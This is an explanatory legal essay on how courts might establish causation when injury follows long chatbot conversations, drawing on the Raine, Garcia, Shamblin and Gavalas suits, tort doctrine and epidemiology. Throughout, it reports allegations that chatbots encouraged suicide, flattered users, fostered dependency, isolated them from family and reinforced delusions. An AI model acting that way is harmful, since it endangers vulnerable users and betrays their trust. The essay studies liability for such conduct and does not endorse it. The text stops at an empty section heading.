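# Legal causation when injury flows from a conversation with a chatbot, not from a single output

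## What an injured person must prove, and the chatbot cases now in court

Legal causation is the link between what a defendant did and the injury a plaintiff (the person suing) suffered, which a court must find before the defendant has to pay. Since October 2024, families and former users in the United States have sued over suicides, killings and psychotic episodes that followed weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. The main defendants are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, which makes Gemini, and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters. Most plaintiffs describe a slow change, in which someone began by talking to the chatbot about homework or video games, came to confide in it and got worse. Few rest their case on a single fatal message. Courts have dealt with slow injuries before, such as asbestos disease, but a conversation is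 an unusual kind of exposure because the injured person helped write it.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

Nearly all the private suits rest on tort law, the branch of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The plaintiff must persuade a judge or jury that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the criminal one, but the claim fails if the plaintiff cannot prove every element.

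Negligence has five elements. An allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the death of a sixteen-year-old Californian named Adam Raine, shows how they fit together. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, his parents allege that in May 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule under which ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm and replaced it with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation.

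Duty concerns whether OpenAI owed its users reasonable care in setting such rules, and breach concerns whether a reasonably careful developer would have kept the refusal. For factual cause, the jury would have to imagine the same months with the old rule in place and decide whether Adam would still have died. Proximate cause, also called scope of liability, is a further legal limit, because any death has many factual causes and the law holds defendants responsible for only some of them. A court could accept that the new rule made a difference and still hold that an intervening act, here Adam's own, puts the death outside OpenAI's responsibility. Damage means an injury that the law recognizes, which nobody disputes in a death case.

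Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective, but the maker can be liable "without proof of negligence or ill intent", according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. A design defect is present in every copy of the product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines allege one in ChatGPT, arguing that it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about. The Raines plead each defect in both strict liability and negligence, which accounts for four of their seven claims.

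Whether strict liability suits this technology is disputed. The law professor John O. McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full consequences of liability without fault, and that it would discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm. Even where strict liability applies, the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the injury.

A plaintiff can sometimes prove breach by showing that the defendant violated a criminal statute, an approach lawyers call negligence per se. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes four suits against OpenAI that take this approach. All four rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also alleges manslaughter. Because these are civil claims, they do not require a prosecutor to have charged anyone.

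When the injured person has died, two kinds of claim may be available. A wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and compensates them for their own loss. A survival claim is the one the dead person could have brought if he had lived, and it passes to his estate or heirs. Adam Raine's parents have brought both. The type of claim determines whose injury the plaintiff has to trace to the chatbot.

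### What a court decides, and when

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which contains untested allegations. The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would make the defendant liable. A plaintiff who survives this stage has shown that her allegations would be legally sufficient if true, but she has not yet proved causation.

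In discovery, the next stage, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The lawyers who petitioned California to manage the ChatGPT suits together predicted terabytes of stored data. Their petition led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, and the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. This is the first stage at which the plaintiff must support a theory of causation with evidence, and a plaintiff whose experts cannot do so may lose without reaching a jury. At trial, the jury decides what happened, ordinarily including whether the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

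A ruling on the merits decides whether the defendant is liable. Summary judgment and a verdict both count, and a dismissal can count if it is granted because the alleged facts do not amount to a legal claim. A refusal to dismiss does not count, and neither does a settlement, which can come at any stage and leaves liability undecided.

### Why a conversation is harder than a single output

If a chatbot gives one wrong answer about a drug dose and a user follows it, a court can ask what would have happened had the answer been right. A long conversation has no single answer to test this way, because removing any one exchange leaves the rest of the history in place. The Raines allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding his anxiety to it by late autumn. They say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April,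 the month he died, while messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold. Cumulative harm is injury of this sort, which builds up over many exchanges, none of which need have been enough to cause it alone.

Because a chatbot responds to what people type, a company can argue that the user steered the conversation where he wanted it to go. Plaintiffs answer that the chatbot steered it. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helped bring a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Who was leading may well differ from one message to the next, and a jury will have thousands of messages to consider.

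A chatbot also generates each reply from the conversation so far, and a memory feature can carry details into new conversations. The petitioners in the Superior Court of California say that several features fostered dependency, including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and heightened sycophancy, meaning the model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or unwell. Focusing on these features helps a plaintiff tie the harm to OpenAI's choices. But because replies depend on the conversation history, each user sees different text, which makes it harder to point to a flaw present in every copy.

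The plaintiff does, however, have a dated, word-for-word record of the conversation, which people hurt in private rarely have, and both sides cite counts from it. In a suit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, his father alleges that Google's systems raised 38 flags for self-harm and violence on the account and that no intervention followed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. In *Raine*, OpenAI answers that ChatGPT pointed Adam toward help more than 100 times, as quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. A log can be used to settle what the software produced and when. It can't be used in the same way to settle what the user would have done without the software, and it covers only the parts of his life that he typed about.

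### The private suits

Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten known suits filed against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, and seven of the ten users involved had died by suicide. The number of suits has since grown several times over. As of December 2026, none of the cases below has produced a reported ruling on the merits. One survived a motion to dismiss and then settled. The others have produced complaints and some procedural orders.

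The oldest of these cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from "Game of Thrones" had encouraged him to take his life, according to JURIST, and brought claims in strict liability and negligence. On May 21, 2025, the judge let the case go forward, as ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reports. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* says that Judge Conway denied the motions to dismiss almost entirely, leaving the company, its two founders and Google as defendants. Her opinion bears on duty, whether such an app is a product, and free speech, and later litigants have to address it. Neither the opinion nor anything after it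 in the case tested causation. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas.

In *Raine*, filed in San Francisco's state court in August 2025, Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Besides the 2024 rule change, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant over thousands of chats and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025, two months before his death. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

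On November 6, 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Some plaintiffs are bereaved families. Others are users who say they survived delusional disorders and seek damages for involuntary commitment, lost reputation and debt. The best known of the seven suits is *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that months of conversation encouraged him to cut himself off from other people, that this isolation led to dependency and severe depression, and that a final four-hour exchange romanticized suicide. A jury could in principle accept their claim about the effect of the months of conversation without accepting their claim about the final exchange, or the reverse.

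On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the petition to coordinate these suits, joining twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the petition; the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage the cases together and rule once on shared questions. It does not merge them as a class action would, and each plaintiff must still prove what caused the injury in their own case. The order stayed all proceedings, including any challenge to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. The proceeding is now in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

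At a hearing there on July 24, 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The Habib suit was filed in October, along with two by surviving users, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation left them with psychosis. Their lawyers expect all three suits to join the proceeding. The coordinated cases have not yet produced a reported ruling on a demurrer or on causation.

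Two suits concern the same two deaths. On August 5, 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The plaintiffs allege that he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o and that it reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco's state court in December 2025, and its case is among the twelve that Judge Murphy coordinated. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks after the bank, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

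OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favor of the state case, and he refused on April 13, 2026. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he had "substantial doubt" that the bank's suit would resolve everything in *Lyons*, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The order is procedural, but his reasoning has some bearing on causation. He observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the risk of a user harming someone else may differ from the risk of him harming himself. The same conversation can therefore lead to liability for one death and not the other.

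Joel Gavalas filed *Gavalas v. Google*, the first such suit over Gemini, in federal court in San Jose on March 4, 2026. The family's lawyer told O'Brien (2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*) that Gavalas's son Jonathan, 36, of Jupiter, Florida, had turned to the chatbot for comfort during a divorce. The father alleges that Jonathan came to see Gemini as a conscious "AI wife", that it sent him, armed, to the area around Miami's airport on an imaginary mission, and that it encouraged his suicide a few days later, in October 2025. The alleged decline took about two months. Google replies that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. AI Law Wiki's account of the docket lists no ruling and ends with a first case management conference set for June 2, 2026.

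Newer suits cover a wider range of cases. On November 4, 2026, a 13-year-old girl's lawyers sued Google over Gemini on her school laptop. They allege that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). Victims of shootings have also sued. The Guardian (2026) reports 30 new suits over an attack in British Columbia, and OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the Florida State University shooting.

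### The suits by states

State attorneys general have brought their own suits. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 for unfair and deceptive practices, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would follow its model. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Each state filed in its own courts, but they used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages.

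According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were not. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. The states also bring claims that have little to do with conversation, including some over the collection of children's data and a count from Iowa over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

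A state suing for deception has less to prove about causation than the Raines do. Its claim depends mainly on what the company told the public and whether it was true, and states can generally seek penalties for deception without proving that the product killed or injured a particular person. The deaths serve as evidence that the company's assurances were false. None of these suits has produced a reported ruling on the merits either. Similar claims against OpenAI are now pending in nine state courts, including Florida's.

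## Factual cause when no single message was enough

Unlike a state suing for deception, a private plaintiff has to connect the company's conduct to one person's injury. Factual cause is the first half of that connection and, on the conventional view, the only half that is really about causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Courts test for it by asking whether the injury would still have happened without the defendant's wrong. This is usually straightforward after a car crash, but after thousands of messages the answer depends on exactly which conduct the court imagines removed.

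### The but-for test and where it fails

Under the but-for test, conduct is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) breaks the test into four steps. The court first identifies the injury, and then the allegedly negligent conduct. Next, it imagines that the defendant had corrected that conduct just enough to stop being negligent, with everything else unchanged. Finally, it asks whether the plaintiff would then probably have escaped the injury.

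The test works well in routine cases. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian is not liable if he could not have stopped at a safe speed either. A man who misuses a dangerous product and admits he would never have read a warning will probably lose his claim that the maker failed to warn him.

The but-for test gives the wrong result when there was more than enough to cause the harm. Suppose a railroad negligently starts a fire that merges with another fire and burns down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The house would have burned without the railroad's fire, so that fire fails the test. The other fire fails for the same reason, so under the test neither fire caused the loss.

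A similar problem arises when many small contributions combine to cause harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904 that Robertson discusses, 26 mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of pollution into a creek and together left it stinking and useless. Even without any one owner's discharge, the creek would have been ruined. The court still held the owners liable by treating them as if they had acted together.

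A long conversation looks more like the creek than the fires, since each message adds a little. But the 26 mills had different owners, while one company's model generates every reply. A court therefore need not test each reply separately, as though each came from a different defendant. It can ask what would have happened without the company's wrongful conduct as a whole, and the ordinary but-for test may be enough. The exceptions to that test matter when something outside the company's control, such as an existing illness or another company's chatbot, might have been enough to cause the injury on its own.

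### Three ways to repair the test

The Restatements of Torts are summaries of the common law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Under the second Restatement, if two forces, such as the two fires, were actively operating and each was enough by itself to cause the harm, a jury could find that the negligent one was a "substantial factor" in causing it.

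The third Restatement dropped the label. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule, and section 27 adds an exception for multiple acts, each of which would have been a but-for cause without the others. A comment extends the exception to acts that suffice only in combination. In its illustration, three people lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff. None could have moved it alone, but any two could have, and all three count as causes. Robertson thinks this goes too far. Under the older rule, the defendant's act had to be sufficient by itself, which would have excluded all 26 mills unless the plaintiff could show joint action or injuries that could not be separated.

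Massachusetts has followed the third Restatement. According to Garmisa (2021), its highest court found the reasons for the change persuasive and adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending, kept the substantial factor test. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), about a 12-year-old boy who could not swim and drowned on a lake outing with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused his death. The jury instructions had defined "proximate cause" in but-for terms, and the Supreme Court disapproved that definition, partly because jurors might take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. A similar misunderstanding could hurt the case of a plaintiff who alleges cumulative harm, because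 the nearest cause would always be the last few messages.

California's current jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), treats conduct as a substantial factor if a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence restores the but-for test by excluding conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it.

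Judges leave that sentence out when independent causes were each sufficient to cause the harm. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds* (2017), a smoking case that the Judicial Council cites, an appeals court also approved leaving it out when there were more than two causes and some combinations of them would have been enough. In a chatbot trial, a company that blames the user's depression would want the jury to hear the sentence. The plaintiff could reply that it doesn't apply because the depression and the chatbot's influence were each sufficient, but she would need evidence that the influence was that strong.

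The word "substantial" can make causation seem easier or harder to prove than it is. Weigand (2019) observes that courts and litigants increasingly treat the substantial factor test as a substitute for the but-for test in any case with several causes. The third Restatement, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation*, rejects that use. A plaintiff who cannot prove but-for cause in an ordinary case should not win by calling the same conduct a substantial factor. Defendants also cannot use the word to escape liability for a small but necessary contribution. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm remains responsible even if another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

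The word "remote" is also a problem. A California appeals court worried that jurors in an asbestos case might take it to mean "long ago" and so disregard exposures from many years before the illness. Jurors could wrongly disregard a chatbot reply from five months before an injury for the same reason.

Richard Wright, a law professor, proposed a more general fix in 1985, the NESS test, which builds on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* defines a cause under this test as a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the example of the fires, the railroad's fire, dry timber and a light wind are together enough to burn the house. Without the railroad's fire, the timber and wind are not enough, so the railroad's fire is a cause. For the creek, suppose that the discharge from any ten mills would have ruined it, but the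 discharge from nine would not. Each mill forms a sufficient set with any nine others, and those nine are not sufficient without it, so all 26 mills are causes.

Fumerton and Kress (2001) wrote that most scholars consider Wright's NESS account an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. English law has reached a similar result without the NESS formula. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) reports that the UK Supreme Court, in a 2021 insurance case, unanimously confirmed that a factor can be a factual cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome. The drawback of NESS is that it counts a great many things as causes. A plaintiff could use it to argue that each harmful reply contributed, but it would not help a jury decide which replies mattered most.

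### What asbestos law offers, and where it stops

Asbestos law has the most developed rules for harm that builds up. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Charles Rutherford, who had worked around many brands of asbestos for 40 years at a naval shipyard and died of lung cancer. His family could not show which company's fibers had started the cancer, because scientists did not know whether such tumors come from accumulated scarring or from a single fiber or group of fibers.

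The court held that a plaintiff need only prove, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose of asbestos, and therefore in the risk of cancer. The plaintiff still had the burden of proving this. Although the jury had assigned Owens-Illinois only 1.2 percent of the fault, the family won a judgment of about $179,000 against it.

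*Rutherford* would help chatbot plaintiffs because, like asbestos plaintiffs, they describe a long exposure in which nobody can identify the harmful part. It would let them rely on the whole conversation rather than a single message. Goldberg Segalla's *California Appellate Court Allows Expert Opinion Testimony on Every Exposure Theory* reports that a California appeals court allowed an expert to testify that every exposure to asbestos contributes to the cumulative dose, although courts in other states have rejected that theory.

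But *Rutherford* was about how to divide responsibility among the many companies whose products had exposed the man to asbestos. A first jury had already found that asbestos caused his cancer, and Owens-Illinois did not contest this on appeal. *Rutherford* therefore gives little help to a plaintiff in most chatbot suits, where there is only one chatbot and a complete log, and the dispute is over whether the exposure as a whole caused the injury.

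The idea of a dose is also harder to apply to messages. Experts on both sides in *Rutherford* agreed that more asbestos meant more risk. Nobody has established such a relationship for chatbot replies, and some replies may lower the risk. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Adam toward help, which amounts to claiming that part of the exposure was protective. Asbestos makers could not claim this about their fibers. Unlike asbestos fibers, each reply also depends on what the user wrote.

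Judges also may not give the asbestos instruction for any other kind of harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*. Whether the rule behind the instruction applies more broadly is disputed. An article on JD Supra maintains that no published opinion has applied it outside asbestos, and that plaintiffs misread *Bockrath v. Aldrich Chemical* (1999) when they cite it for the opposite view. But the court in *Major* read *Bockrath* as extending the rule to other toxic substances. Even on that reading, a court would have to extend the rule much further to cover conversation.

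### Choosing what to remove

Leah, a hypothetical user, exchanges 3,000 messages with a chatbot over six months, in 150 sessions of 20 messages each. She starts out lonely, withdraws from her friends and is eventually hospitalized with severe depression. After message 1,800, in the fourth month, she begins telling the chatbot that she is thinking about suicide.

Now suppose, unrealistically, that every message adds one point to a score and that Leah falls ill if the score passes 2,000. Deleting any one of the 3,000 messages leaves a score of 2,999, so no single message is a but-for cause, although the 3,000 together clearly are. Under NESS, each message is a cause, because any 2,001 messages are enough to make her ill and removing one from that set leaves 2,000, which is not enough.

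The court could also remove something larger, such as the chatbot's memory feature. If each session began afresh, each message might have half the effect, for a final score of 1,500, and Leah would stay well. If the chatbot instead ended a session whenever her messages showed a risk of suicide, the result would depend on what she did next. She might open a new session at once and carry on to 3,000, or she might give up on the chatbot after a few interruptions and call a friend, and the score would stop not far above 1,800.

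| What the court removes or corrects | Final score | What Leah must prove about causation |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 2,999 | That this message made the difference, which in the example it cannot have done |
| One session | 2,980 | That this session had an unusually strong effect, as a final night's conversation might |
| The memory feature | 1,500 | That the chatbot would have affected her much less if it had not carried her history forward |
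| The failure to end sessions after a sign of risk | About 1,800 to 3,000 | That the company could have detected the risk, and that she would then have stayed away or found help |
| The whole product | 0 | That neither her loneliness nor another chatbot would have led to the same illness |

The points are fictional, and real messages differ greatly in weight. Whether experts can estimate effects like these, for example from statistics on other users, is a matter of evidence. The example shows that the same log supports opposite answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

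The case of Zane Shamblin's parents is a real example of the choice, because they complain about both months of isolating conversation and a final four-hour exchange. If a jury imagines only the last session removed, it must leave in place the dependency that they say the earlier months created.

### Whether the choice decides the case

One objection is that if the unit of analysis determines the answer, either side could win by persuading the court to adopt the unit that favors it. The company would almost always win if the court tested each message separately, while asking whether the injury would have happened without the entire product would nearly guarantee the plaintiff's success. Factual cause would then depend on how the case is framed, although the law treats it as a question of fact.

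Neither side is free to choose what the jury removes from the imagined world, because the alleged breach determines it. CALI's torts casebook *Negligence* explains that the imagined world begins with what the defendant did wrong. The Judicial Council of California likewise defines "conduct" in its instruction as the culpable acts or omissions on which the claim rests. If Leah claims that the memory feature was defective, the jury removes that feature and leaves the rest of the chatbot running. It removes the whole product only if she proves that offering it to her at all was wrongful.

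Product cases already work this way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the plaintiff blamed a defect in her car's crash protection for her broken ankles. GM had evidence that the crash was violent enough to break them even without the defect, and the Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that point. The court compared the crash with the same crash in a car without the defect, rather than with a situation in which she had no car.

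This reply seems right to me as an account of the rule, but it does not dispose of the objection entirely.

 

The plaintiff chooses which breach to allege, and a broader allegation makes causation easier to prove but breach harder. If she alleges that the company should have ended sessions after talk of suicide, breach may be fairly easy to prove, but she will find it hard to show that ending them would have saved the user. If she alleges instead that the company should not have sold the chatbot at all, she can much more easily show that the user would have been better off without it, but it is much harder to show that selling it was wrongful.

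Even when the breach is clear, the correction can also be uncertain. A careful developer might have removed Leah's memory feature, or kept it but had it discard conversations about despair. Robertson's third step calls for the smallest correction that makes the conduct non-negligent, and a smaller correction prevents less of the harm. If discarding only those conversations would have lowered her score no further than 2,400, she loses. The Raines have an advantage here because they allege that OpenAI itself used a stricter rule until May 2024, so their jury would not have to invent the alternative.

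If two breaches by the same company, such as memory and sycophancy, would each have been enough to make Leah ill, she would still have become ill if the company had corrected only one. It would be strange if the company could use one defect as its defense to the other. A court that finds both wrongful can ask whether she would have become ill if both had been corrected, or it can treat each as a cause, as with the two fires.

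*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers a way to list the candidate causes by dividing an AI system into layers of human decisions: the objective the system learns to pursue, its training, its deployment, the user's prompts, and oversight after release. Sycophancy would mostly belong to training, a rule for ending sessions to deployment, and a failure to act on warning signs to oversight. Hilbert also notes that the plaintiffs in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a social media case that reached a jury, challenged design choices such as beauty filters. The layers help a plaintiff identify whose decision she is challenging, but she still has to prove that a different decision would have changed the outcome.

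### Failing to interrupt, and encouraging

A chatbot company can contribute to an injury through what its model writes or what the company fails to do about it. *Mitchell* involved both an act and a failure to act. The parents on the lake outing left the children unwatched for long periods, and their 14-year-old son rocked the paddleboard until it tipped. A jury can decide whether the rocking was a factual cause by asking what would have happened without it. For the parents' failure to watch, the jury has to imagine supervision that never happened and work out whether a watching adult would have stopped the boys or reached the victim in time.

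Omissions can still be causes. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that omissions usually contribute through the failure of a process that would have prevented the result. The plaintiff therefore has to describe that process and show that it would have worked.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature shows how long such a process can be. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the company began introducing it in May 2026. An adult user can nominate someone whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Suppose Leah argues that she should have had this feature and would have signed up for it. The feature would have prevented her injury only if the software flagged her conversation, a reviewer agreed, her contact saw the notice in time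 and acted on it, and that action was effective. If each of these five steps is 85 percent likely once the one before it has succeeded, the whole chain has a 44 percent chance of working, which falls short of "more likely than not". Jurors are unlikely to make this calculation themselves, but a defense lawyer may present it to them.

The company will also argue that a user who ignored dozens of hotline referrals might have ignored one more, like the man who would not have read the warning. A plaintiff can answer that the ignored referrals are weak evidence of whether ending the conversation would have prevented the injury, because a user can skip a referral and keep talking.

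Factual cause is even harder to establish when two people failed to act. In *Saunders System v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case that Robertson recounts, a company leased out a car whose brakes did not work, and the driver hit someone without ever pressing the pedal. Repairing the brakes would not have helped because the driver did not use them, and pressing the pedal would not have stopped the car. The court's reasoning cleared both the company and the driver, which the torts scholar William Prosser thought badly wrong. The chatbot equivalent is a company that fails to alert a relative who would have ignored the alert. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright ranks such cases as the most conceptually difficult in causation.

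Active encouragement is easier to fit into the tests. The jury replaces the encouraging replies with careful ones and asks whether the user would still have been injured. If his despair alone would have been enough to cause the injury, the plaintiff can try to use the two-fires rule, since the second Restatement's wording covers forces that are "actively operating". She would have to show that the encouragement alone was also enough, which is hard to prove when it consisted only of words.

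Courts have sometimes extended that rule beyond active forces. In *Sanders v. American Body Armor* (1995), two bullets killed a police officer, and either wound would have been fatal. His vest should have stopped one bullet, but the other struck outside the area it covered. A Florida appeals court rejected the argument that the vest's failure made no difference because he would have died anyway. The manufacturer still won on another ground. A plaintiff could compare a chatbot's missing safeguard to the vest.

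Most of the complaints combine the two theories. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini encouraged his son and that Google failed to act on its own warning flags. In *Raine*, a single act fits both theories. OpenAI allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT refuse with an instruction never to quit the conversation, which removed a safeguard and also made ChatGPT more likely to keep Adam talking. His parents must prove that a refusal would have led him somewhere safer if they rely on the lost safeguard, or that he would have lived without the replies that followed if they rely on the encouragement.

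## Evidence that a conversation caused the injury

If a jury has to compare the chatbot with a hypothetical alternative, it needs evidence that the user would have fared better with the alternative. In suits over drugs and chemicals, that evidence usually comes from expert witnesses, who rely on studies of many people and an examination of the plaintiff. Chatbot plaintiffs can also use studies, although most are recent and concern milder harms than those in court. They also have a transcript of the conversation that allegedly caused the injury.

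Courts distinguish general causation, whether something can cause this kind of injury, from specific causation, whether it did so in this person. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the science manual for federal judges, explain that epidemiology, the study of disease in groups, mainly addresses general causation. A plaintiff must prove both. Proof that chatbots can deepen delusions would not show that one made Leah, the hypothetical user with 3,000 messages, severely depressed. Her psychiatrist's opinion that it did would be weak evidence if nobody had shown that a chatbot can cause severe depression.

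### Which experts a jury may hear

The judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert. In federal court, where *Lyons* and *Gavalas* are pending, judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They examine the expert's methods and leave the jury to choose between competing conclusions. The review can be exacting. Schachtman Law, a blog by a defense-side lawyer, describes one group of cases in which a federal judge held four days of hearings and wrote a 97-page decision, unfavorable to the plaintiffs, on expert evidence.

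The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California state court, where the leading decision on expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, the California Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert's testimony on lost profits. The expert had assumed that a dental implant company with about half a percent of the world market would have grown to rival the industry's leaders if the university had not broken its contract. Under *Sargon*, a judge should exclude an opinion if experts could not reasonably rely on the material behind it, if that material does not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The court also warned judges not to resolve scientific controversies themselves.

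An expert on how Leah's life would have gone without the memory feature has to describe a hypothetical world in detail, as the *Sargon* expert did. Such testimony may still be admissible, and the judge in *K.G.M. v. Meta* did admit expert testimony on harm from social media. But the expert has to show how the data lead to the conclusion.

### From a group's risk to one person's injury

Suppose that each year 10 of every 100,000 people who do not use companion chatbots enter a hospital with psychosis, and that 25 of every 100,000 otherwise similar users do. These figures are invented. The relative risk, or RR, is 25 divided by 10, which is 2.5. Of the 25 users, 10 would have fallen ill anyway, and the other 15 would not have. Nobody can tell which are which, but a user picked at random from the 25 has a 15 in 25 chance of being one of the extra cases. The general formula is:

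Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk of 2.5, this gives 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent. With a relative risk of 1.5, it gives 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 percent.

The estimated probability of causation exceeds 50 percent only when the relative risk is above 2. Because civil plaintiffs must show that causation is more likely than not, some courts look for a doubled risk. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a federal court in New York excluded causation testimony and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk greater than 2.

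The formula is too crude to serve as a fixed threshold because it treats the plaintiff as an average member of the group. A doctor who can rule out drugs, family history and other causes may have good grounds for a higher figure. Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority. Suppose everyone starts with the same risk of psychosis, and heavy use multiplies that risk by ten in 2 percent of people but has no effect on the rest. The average relative risk is only 1.18, and the formula gives 15 percent. For a user in the vulnerable 2 percent, the correct figure is 90 percent, but she has to prove that she belongs to that group.

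The formula is also misleading when exposure hastens an injury that would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 people prone to psychosis would all have a first episode within five years, 20 in each year. A chatbot brings every episode forward by a year, except that those due in the first year happen immediately. In the first year 40 people fall ill instead of 20, so the relative risk is 2 and the formula gives a 50 percent probability of causation. Over the full five years 100 people fall ill either way, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the chatbot hastened every episode.

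The judges' manual and the reporters of the third Restatement both warn about this problem. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) counters that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for specific periods after first exposure. Those figures help, but in the example even the first-year figure misses half of the people affected. A year of lost health is an injury, though it may bring lower damages than an illness the person would otherwise never have had.

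### What the controlled trials compared

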